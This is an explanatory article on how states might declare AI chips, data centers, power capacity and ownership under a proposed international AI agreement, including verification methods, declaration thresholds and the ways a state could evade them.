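# Declarations of AI data centers, chip inventories and chip production under an international agreement

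## What a compute declaration is and why an AI agreement would need one

A compute declaration is a state's formal account of the AI computing hardware it holds, given to other states or to an organization acting for them. It covers where the state's data centers are, how many AI chips they contain, how much power they can draw and who owns them. Researchers have proposed such declarations as part of an international agreement to limit or regulate AI development, but no such agreement is in force. The idea comes from arms control, where states have for decades declared nuclear material, chemical weapons and conventional forces to one another.

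### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip can do far more of these operations at once than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Developers train large models on a cluster, a group of chips (often thousands) wired together closely enough to work on a single calculation. A data center is the building or campus that houses such equipment, with its power supply and cooling. "Compute" means computing power and, loosely, the hardware that supplies it.

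FLOP measures the number of arithmetic operations performed, as in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them. The units differ in the same way as kilometers and kilometers per hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

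*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 chip running at its full rated speed would take about 640 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand of them would take 23 days, or 47 days at half speed. Anyone who knows how many chips a state has and how fast they are can therefore calculate the most training it could have done in a given period, which is the main reason for interest in chip inventories.

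### Why rules on AI become rules on hardware

Governments have used the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for an AI model's capability and risk, because a developer knows that figure in advance. A government worried about dangerous models would presumably prefer to regulate what they can do, but Belfield explains that developers often learn this only after training a model, and sometimes only after releasing it.

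Hardware also has practical advantages, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five. The most capable models need large amounts of compute. The installations are big enough to detect. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them, which is hardly possible with data or algorithms once copies exist. Compute can be measured. Finally, few companies make the hardware, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

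This supply chain is also a reason to count chips and not only buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, recommends tracking mainly the chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification says that many data centers train no AI and that the narrow supply chain for chips is easier to secure.

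Computation is an imperfect stand-in for AI capability, and it gets worse with time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a task that once took 10,000 chips would take about 370. A single invention can reduce it faster than the trend. The paper also cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations 7.2-fold.

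Training spread over many sites is a second difficulty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small facilities too. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if either development went far. An agreement would still need a hardware list, since all of these models run on chips, but a list with a permanently fixed lower limit would cover less of the danger every year.

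### Correctness and completeness

An agreement would need both baseline and periodic declarations. In the baseline declaration, a state lists everything it holds when the agreement takes effect. Periodic declarations update that list at fixed intervals to reflect purchases, sales, transfers and scrapped equipment.

Scher and colleagues argue against skipping the baseline count of existing chips. The case for skipping it is that chip production grows so quickly that new chips soon outnumber old ones, and that following chips out of a handful of factories is far easier than finding those already scattered across the world. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world total. This is convincing for an agreement that aims to stop any large training run. An incomplete baseline would do less harm in a looser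 agreement meant only to give governments a general picture of who is building what.

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete, terms familiar from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. A tax return, for example, can be accurate in every line and still omit a bank account. An auditor who only compares each line with the taxpayer's documents won't find the omission.

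With chips, correctness is easier to test than completeness. If a state declares 20,000 chips at a site, inspectors can go there and count them. Finding an omitted site requires other evidence, such as sales records, electricity consumption, satellite images or tips from employees. Even a fairly small omission can matter a great deal. Suppose a state accurately declares 45,000 of its 50,000 H100s, making its declaration 90% complete. Running at half their rated speed, the 5,000 undeclared chips could secretly train a model using about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

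### What the other checks test

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps show that it is complying. Unilateral methods can show in broad terms how a country is investing in chips and power, but they reveal little about what the chips are computing. A compute declaration is about the simplest cooperative step a state can take, and most of the later steps depend on it.

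*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, divides verification into two parts. The first is to verify that the declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules. A verifier has to establish that models and outputs were produced the way the developer claims, and then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. The verifier has to account for all the work done in known data centers and make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

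Baker and colleagues are describing declarations of how compute is used, such as for a particular training run or model. Their scheme also depends on a separate declaration of hardware, for two reasons. First, verifiers need a list of sites to distinguish known data centers, whose work they can account for, from hidden ones. Second, they need the number of chips to do that accounting. One method in the paper uses power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data center has done, then checks whether the declared jobs add up to that total. If the declared chip count is too low, the expected total may also be too low, and the uncounted computing could be used for a hidden training run.

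The same paper describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Several verification methods work by comparing what they observe with what has been declared. A network tap, for instance, is used to find discrepancies between the traffic and the uses that the operator has declared. Whistleblowers and spies can work without a declaration, but having one makes their findings stronger evidence. Suppose an intelligence service learns of 8,000 AI chips in a warehouse. If no state has ever had to list its chips, the discovery proves very little, because the owner may be running an ordinary business. If the chips had to be declared and were not, the omission is itself a breach, and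 nobody has to establish what the chips were doing. Similarly, Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a state's refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation.

Scher and colleagues expect states to put very little trust in each other's reports. Under a voluntary scheme, they write, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, but it names self-reporting as one of the places to begin, because sophisticated verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and install. These positions are compatible if states make declarations first and the means of checking them follow.

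A state's report of what chips it owns can be checked, at least for correctness, years before a report of how it uses them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers of verification until research has made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. By contrast, according to MIRI, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras almost immediately with existing technology, if states let them in.

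The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts about a data center, such as its location and computing capacity, can reveal other strategically valuable information, and governments may resist declaring them for that reason.

### The main proposals

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) by capping the size of training runs and restricting some research. To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep all but small groups of chips in monitored facilities. It would find the chips through mandatory reporting, along with intelligence work, power monitoring and short-notice inspections.

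Harack and colleagues examine five families of possible agreements, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI development, and ask whether states could verify each one, without arguing for a single treaty. For rules on data center computing, they sketch a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware in the data centers with a separate data center that all parties have checked and trust.

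Belfield's plan is the closest to the nuclear model. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor national regulation of the most advanced AI, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. It would start with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. Access to chips thus gives states a selfish reason to report. Scher and colleagues also offer benefits to states that join, but their scheme depends more on the two leading powers fearing the technology enough to press everyone else to join.

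The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another system, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before granting access. These notices would cover planned training runs, so they would not by themselves show how many chips a country has.

### What exists at the end of 2026

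No treaty requires a state to declare its AI chips, data centers or chip production. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and suggested starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Diplomacy in 2026 has made limited progress toward such measures.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in Geneva on July 7 with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). The General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a forum for discussion, and its second session will take place in New York in May 2027 (王 and 陈, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly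 an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Such a body could one day receive compute declarations. The United States did not join the September call (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026).

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two countries are also meant to use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits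 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

An incident channel could get two rivals used to sharing information about AI, but neither it nor a promise about military decisions requires an inventory of hardware. The two governments still compete over that hardware. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

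## What a state would report: sites, chips, power and owners

Under Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each state would file a register of all its chip clusters above a small size. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its AI chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and the interconnects (the links that carry data between chips). It has no entry for power, cooling, owner, operator or tenant, even though the draft's definition of "AI hardware" includes power supplies and cooling equipment. Inspectors could count chips without these details, but they would have little to compare the count with and would not know whose chips they were counting.

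### Location and site plan

Coordinates show inspectors where to go and let analysts find the site in satellite images. Existing arms control agreements call for coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, according to *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018). In North Korea, the paper's example, this narrows the location to a rectangle of about 1.15 by 0.89 miles. A rectangle that size in an industrial park could contain several data centers, so a state would also need to supply a site plan. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent because it included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

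Nuclear operators already supply such details on the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire*. They name the legally responsible owner and operator, state the facility's purpose and whether it is planned, under construction or running, and attach a plan of the perimeter, nearby buildings, roads and railways. Inspectors can use the form as a checklist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the forms from American facilities, estimates that each takes 360 hours to complete. The version for reactors, *Research and Power Reactors*, also covers rated heat and electricity output, the number of reactors and the coolant. For a data center, the close equivalents would be power capacity, the number of computer halls and the cooling system.

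### Chips, serial numbers and interconnects

A verifier can calculate a site's computing capacity from the type and number of its chips. Scher and colleagues propose keeping broken and surplus chips on the register until the verification body certifies their destruction. Otherwise a state could falsely report working chips as scrap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the list would not find unlisted chips, so inspectors would also have to search for them.

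A state could truck chips between data centers to fill gaps during inspections, but inspectors who record serial numbers will notice the same chip at two sites. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how a state could similarly borrow nuclear material from another facility, or put dummy items in place of missing ones. Labels can be forged, but some chips, including the H100, also contain a secret cryptographic key that could prove their identity electronically. Scher and Thiergart doubt, however, that existing chips are secure against the most capable states.

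Interconnects, the links between chips, help show whether the chips can train a large model together. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, while using a finished model to answer questions requires much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. Such a group could run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. Two sites with identical chip counts can pose different risks. Operators can add cables later, so inspectors would need to recheck this entry.

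### From nuclear inventories to a hardware report

The nuclear counterpart of a chip list is the physical inventory listing. A facility counts and measures all its nuclear material, and the state sends the IAEA an itemized list with the type, quantity, location and physical form of each batch. The IAEA compares this with the book inventory, which is the previous count plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that has left. A small difference is normal for powders and liquids because measurements are inexact. For countable items, the IAEA expects no difference and investigates any it finds. Chips are countable, so if a data center is three chips short, either the chips are missing or someone has made a bookkeeping mistake.

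*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and adapts this one into a "Hardware Inventory Report". AI developers or data center operators would list all the hardware at a site, including chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Listing the other hardware makes it possible to check the chip count. If H100s come eight to a server, 60,000 of them need 7,500 servers, and an operator with 9,000 such servers would have to explain the other 1,500. Krawec's list is more detailed than the MIRI register, but it too lacks power capacity and ownership.

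Krawec rates the near-term feasibility of the report she proposes as low because it would need a central verification body with the power to compel companies to file, and no such body exists. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip ownership and location as highly feasible within a year. The assessments differ less than they appear to, because Scher and Thiergart assume governments are already strongly committed to an agreement, while Krawec considers what is feasible under present institutions.

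### Checking chips against power

A useful power declaration would give separate figures for the grid connection, on-site generation and IT power, which is the power available to the computers themselves. The rest of a site's power goes mainly to cooling. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calculates total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. When it does not know the number of chips, it sometimes estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from outside. Other states could therefore check a declared cooling system against satellite images.

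Suppose a state declares 60,000 H100s at a site with 100 MW of total power. A common rule of thumb is 1 kW per H100, including cooling, so the site could support about 100,000, and the state would need to explain the remaining 40 MW. There may be an innocent explanation, such as empty halls awaiting equipment or computers not used for AI. Scher and colleagues would discourage states from mixing AI and non-AI computers at one site, which would make the second explanation less common.

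The rule of thumb is too low, though. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip before cooling. The 40 MW gap then mostly or entirely disappears:

| Assumption | Power needed by 60,000 H100s | Left over from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW per chip, cooling included | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| Nvidia's server rating, times 1.2 | 92 MW | 8 MW |
| Nvidia's server rating, times 1.4 | 107 MW | none (7 MW short) |

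The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also starts from server power and adds an uncertain allowance for other computing equipment, which would narrow the gap further. But even 8 MW can run about 5,000 H100s, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 within a few months. The check can expose a large lie about a site, but not one small enough to fall within the margin of error.

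That margin grows with the size of the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the expected 2026 capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest data center, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If a verifier knew such a site's total power but not whether to divide it by 1.2 or 1.4, the uncertainty would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of the leading data centers of mid-2024. Inspectors could remove most of this uncertainty by metering the computers and the whole facility separately.

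They would also have to distinguish power capacity from consumption. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use on average only 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An electricity bill showing an average of 70 MW is therefore consistent with a full 100 MW site.

Newer chips change the calculation again. By January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The world's AI chips then totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent.

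The chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers are roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and draw roughly 1.4 times the power. At those ratios, and with the 1.2 multiplier, a 100 MW site can run about 65,000 H100s or 47,000 of the newer chips, which have the computing capacity of 117,000 H100s. A state that declared those 47,000 chips as H100s would pass a simple count while hiding 60% of its computing capacity. The power figures would reveal the false declaration, since 47,000 H100s need only about 72 MW.

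### Owner, operator and tenant

Several companies may share control of one data center. The owner of the chips can sell or move them, the operator controls access to the building and its meters, and the tenant decides what the chips compute. Inspectors may need answers from all of them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. The IAEA questionnaire has spaces for the owner and operator but not for a tenant, so a data center version would need to add one.

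More than one state may have grounds to report the same chips. For example, an American firm might own 20,000 chips that a Singaporean firm houses in Johor, Malaysia, and a Chinese developer rents. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards apply to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. This broad wording leaves few gaps, but applied to chips it could lead all four states to report the same machines, and a verification body that added up their reports would count 80,000. Scher and colleagues refer to clusters "within their jurisdiction", which also leaves unclear which state should report, since states claim some authority over their companies abroad.

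Under the simplest rule, each state would count the chips on its territory, so only Malaysia's total would include the 20,000 chips. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and inspectors need the host state's permission to enter. IAEA accounting similarly ties each inventory to a defined area. The home states of the owner, the operator and the tenant could list their companies' foreign holdings and rentals separately, with serial numbers, for cross-checking only.

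This rule fails if the host state has not joined the agreement, so the owner's state should then count the chips. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by denying AI chips to non-members.

Totals by location can also mislead. In the Johor example, China's total would omit 20,000 chips on which a Chinese company could train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* addresses the same problem by estimating how much computing five leading developers use, whoever owns it. A verification body would need totals both by location and by user. The MIRI draft would widen the gap between the two, because it would move small clusters into bigger data centers while their owners kept using them remotely.

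### Keeping the details confidential

Companies do not want competitors to learn how many chips they have, how they connect them or who their customers are. Armed forces may not want to reveal that a site exists, and a list of sites could also serve as a list of targets. The locations of the largest data centers, however, are hardly secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Secrecy matters more for smaller and military sites, and for what is inside the buildings.

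The established way to protect sensitive data in declarations is to file them confidentially. The IAEA treats completed questionnaires as confidential, and Krawec would do the same with hardware reports, partly because companies would be more willing to take part. Confidentiality keeps the data from the public and competitors, but it does much less for a government that worries mainly about the other party to the agreement, if that party receives the filings.

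A state could instead report aggregated figures, such as a national total. These are fine for publication but too coarse for verification. If a country has ten 100 MW sites and 40 MW at one of them is unexplained, the gap is 4% of the national total, well within the uncertainty about how much power cooling uses.

A state could use cryptography to commit to a full list now and reveal it later. Philippe and colleagues designed such a scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, its hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash, or recover the original text from the hash if that text includes a long random number.

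The map divides the country into 151,200 grid points, with an entry for each that either describes a site or records that there is none. The state hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and hands over only that final hash. To reveal one site later, it supplies the entry and the few hashes that connect it to the final one. The other side repeats the calculation to check whether anyone has altered the entry, without learning anything about the rest of the map.

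The scheme also helps test whether a declaration is complete. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to reveal the entry for that location. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could visit later to check the details. If it was empty, a special inspection would have to follow. An entry can also have layers, so a state could reveal that a data center exists but keep the number of chips sealed until shortly before a visit. Until then, nobody else could compare the number of chips with the site's power supply.

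*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a more elaborate scheme. Each warhead has a chain of sealed records, one for every movement, inspection or other event. With each new record, the state supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the change follows the treaty's rules without revealing what the change was. The system combines American and Russian hash functions to ease distrust of the mathematics. The developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

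Sealing a list prevents a state from changing its account later, but the account can still be false. It is only as accurate as the records behind it. Perry relies on the warhead databases that the United States and Russia already keep for their own purposes and have strong reasons to keep accurate. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no comparable central records for AI chips.

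## How large a facility must be before it is declared

Every register of AI chips needs a declaration threshold, a size below which a state need not report a facility. If the threshold is too high, a state can keep a dangerous amount of computing off the register without breaking any rule. Scher and Thiergart describe twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together could carry out a training run that needs 100,000. If the threshold were 10,000 per site, the state would not have to declare any of them. They write that a government set on cheating could afford to split the run even if doing so made it 30% more expensive. Epoch AI warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant AI computing capacity.

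The lower the threshold, the more facilities states must declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is roughly the power that 100 H100s need. Many of these contain no AI chips, but the estimate shows how steeply the count rises as the threshold falls. If each declaration took even 36 hours, a tenth of what an IAEA design questionnaire takes, 20,000 of them would occupy about 360 people for a year. A low threshold also covers sites that nobody could find if a state left them out, so a state could cheat with little risk while honest states did all the paperwork.

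### The proposed thresholds

Scher and colleagues propose that states register any group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building would be exactly at the threshold, so adding a third would require registration.

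Two other proposals start higher. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for clusters faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, would apply stricter verification to fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. Neither figure is strictly a declaration threshold, but a government can hardly license a cluster it doesn't know about, so the threshold for declaration would have to be at least as low.

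Dividing each speed by the H100's 990 trillion operations per second puts the three on one scale:

| Proposal | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 2 years | 40 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ | about 100 | 116 days | 6.3 years |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ | about 1,000 | 12 days | 7.6 months |

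Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which the draft agreement requires approval for a training run, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. They assume that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and gets half the chips' top 8-bit speed. Together the chips then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about their top 16-bit speed. A small laboratory could therefore use undeclared chips to pass the first limit in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far been harmless.

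One such cluster would need two years, but eight working together without much loss of efficiency would need only three months. Their 128 chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids this kind of pooling, but the threshold alone would not reveal it.

The other proposals can allow larger undeclared clusters because they ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher. A cluster at Aguirre's threshold would need 32 years to reach that limit. The gap between 16 chips and 1,000 comes mostly from disagreement about how much training is dangerous. The United States set a still higher threshold in a 2023 order, since rescinded, that required reports on single data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

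None of these numbers is exact. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which also uses 16, calls its figures guesses and notes that 16 is twice the limit the accompanying book describes as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also expect the threshold might have to drop to eight. They started higher partly because smaller clusters are harder to find and partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

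### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which is the low end of the threefold to sixtyfold range that Barnett (2026) cites in *The Closing Window*. At threefold, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after the second to keep the same capabilities out of reach of facilities below it. It would reach a single H100 after two and a half years, or after eight months at sixtyfold. Barnett expects rules based on computing power to become unworkable at some point if progress continues unchecked, for instance if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

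This is why Scher and colleagues combine their threshold with a ban on much AI research. Even a ban that only slowed progress would delay the need to lower the threshold. Without a ban, the threshold would have to be lowered often, and each cut would require thousands of owners to file for the first time.

Because some chips are faster than others, it matters whether the limit counts chips or H100-equivalents. A limit of 16 chips would let a state keep 16 of the processors in Nvidia's GB200 servers undeclared, or about 40 H100-equivalents. One standard GB200 rack has 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents. That is eleven times the limit in the MIRI draft, so a company that bought a single rack would have to declare it.

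As computing gets cheaper, ordinary businesses and university departments would cross a fixed threshold without doing anything unusual. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. At that rate, the $500,000 that bought 16 H100-equivalents in 2025 would buy about 27 in 2027.

### What outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that other states could find undeclared data centers down to a size of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Sites of that size are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

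Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building is an AI data center, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists backup generators and electrical substations among the features that identify one in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

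Electricity records are also weak evidence of a data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night too. At 100 kW, the candidates include millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a state can avoid the grid by generating its own power.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be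 able to detect smaller sites, while a state that actively hid a site might be able to conceal a larger one than the figure suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues give a similar but untested ranking. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Every threshold in the table is therefore well below the size that outsiders can reliably find.

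The gap will probably widen. A site's cooling and power supply depend on how many megawatts it uses, but the computing that each megawatt supports grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 after three years. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

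A state could respond by setting the threshold at the smallest facility size that can be detected. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did something similar by leaving out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But with that threshold, an agreement to stop large training runs would permit the twenty-site scheme described above. A lower threshold is still useful because satellites are not the only way to find chips. Sales records or a former employee can expose an undeclared purchase of 500 chips. However, a low threshold would make it harder for a verification body to certify a declaration as complete.

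### Counting by chip, cluster, site or owner

The same threshold can cover very different sets of facilities, depending on whether it applies to each site, owner or cluster. Suppose one company owns twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and the threshold is 10,000 H100s. A threshold per site would cover none of them. A threshold per owner would cover all 100,000 chips. A threshold per cluster would cover them only if the links between the sites were fast enough for the sites to count as one cluster.

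Rules for declaring sites must also define a site. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same hardware owner or operator and are near each other, with about 10 km as a rule-of-thumb limit. This works for a catalog, but in a treaty it would tempt companies to stay under the size threshold by spacing their buildings just over 10 km apart.

Rules based on the size of a cluster of connected chips target the danger most closely, but an operator can evade them by unplugging cables before an inspection and reconnecting them afterwards. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting all chips in the same place as one cluster, whether or not they are connected.

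Proposals for domestic regulation offer a precedent for setting thresholds by owner. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that rules for AI developers might apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. A threshold based on an owner's total chips would work the same way, so an owner could not avoid declaration by splitting its chips among sites. A company could still divide its chips among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count all chips under common control. Even then, it would do little to stop a government from avoiding declaration by spreading its chips among twenty unrelated firms.

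If every chip had to be registered, states could not avoid declaring a large facility by splitting it into smaller ones. But registration would require a precise definition of an AI chip, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the US government had to revise the one in its export controls. Gaming processors can also run AI, and people own millions of them. Instead of universal registration, Scher and colleagues ask states only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. They expect few chips to be left over once states have listed all the clusters.

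### Rules against splitting

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among several cloud companies to "structuring" in finance, where someone makes many small payments so that none triggers a money-laundering report. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), investigators might detect a split training run from the volume of data that groups of chips exchange and the internet addresses they contact. This would be hard unless cloud companies shared information, because each would see only its own part of the run. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for similar patterns, though a skilled adversary might evade detection.

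The draft by Scher and colleagues bans states from breaking up or reassigning a cluster to get it below the threshold, rotating small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or combining small groups into a large one. The first ban depends on motive, which is difficult to prove. A university might move eight chips to another building because it ran out of space. The bans would work best alongside a rule that adds up each owner's holdings, which requires no proof of motive.

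Barnett also mentions limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, in addition to its speed. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The weights (learned numbers) of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, so sixteen H100s with 80 GB each, or 1.28 TB in total, have enough memory to run such a model. Training it normally takes several times as much memory as running it. A memory limit would therefore make it harder to train a large model across many small clusters, though developers could look for ways to divide the model itself among them.

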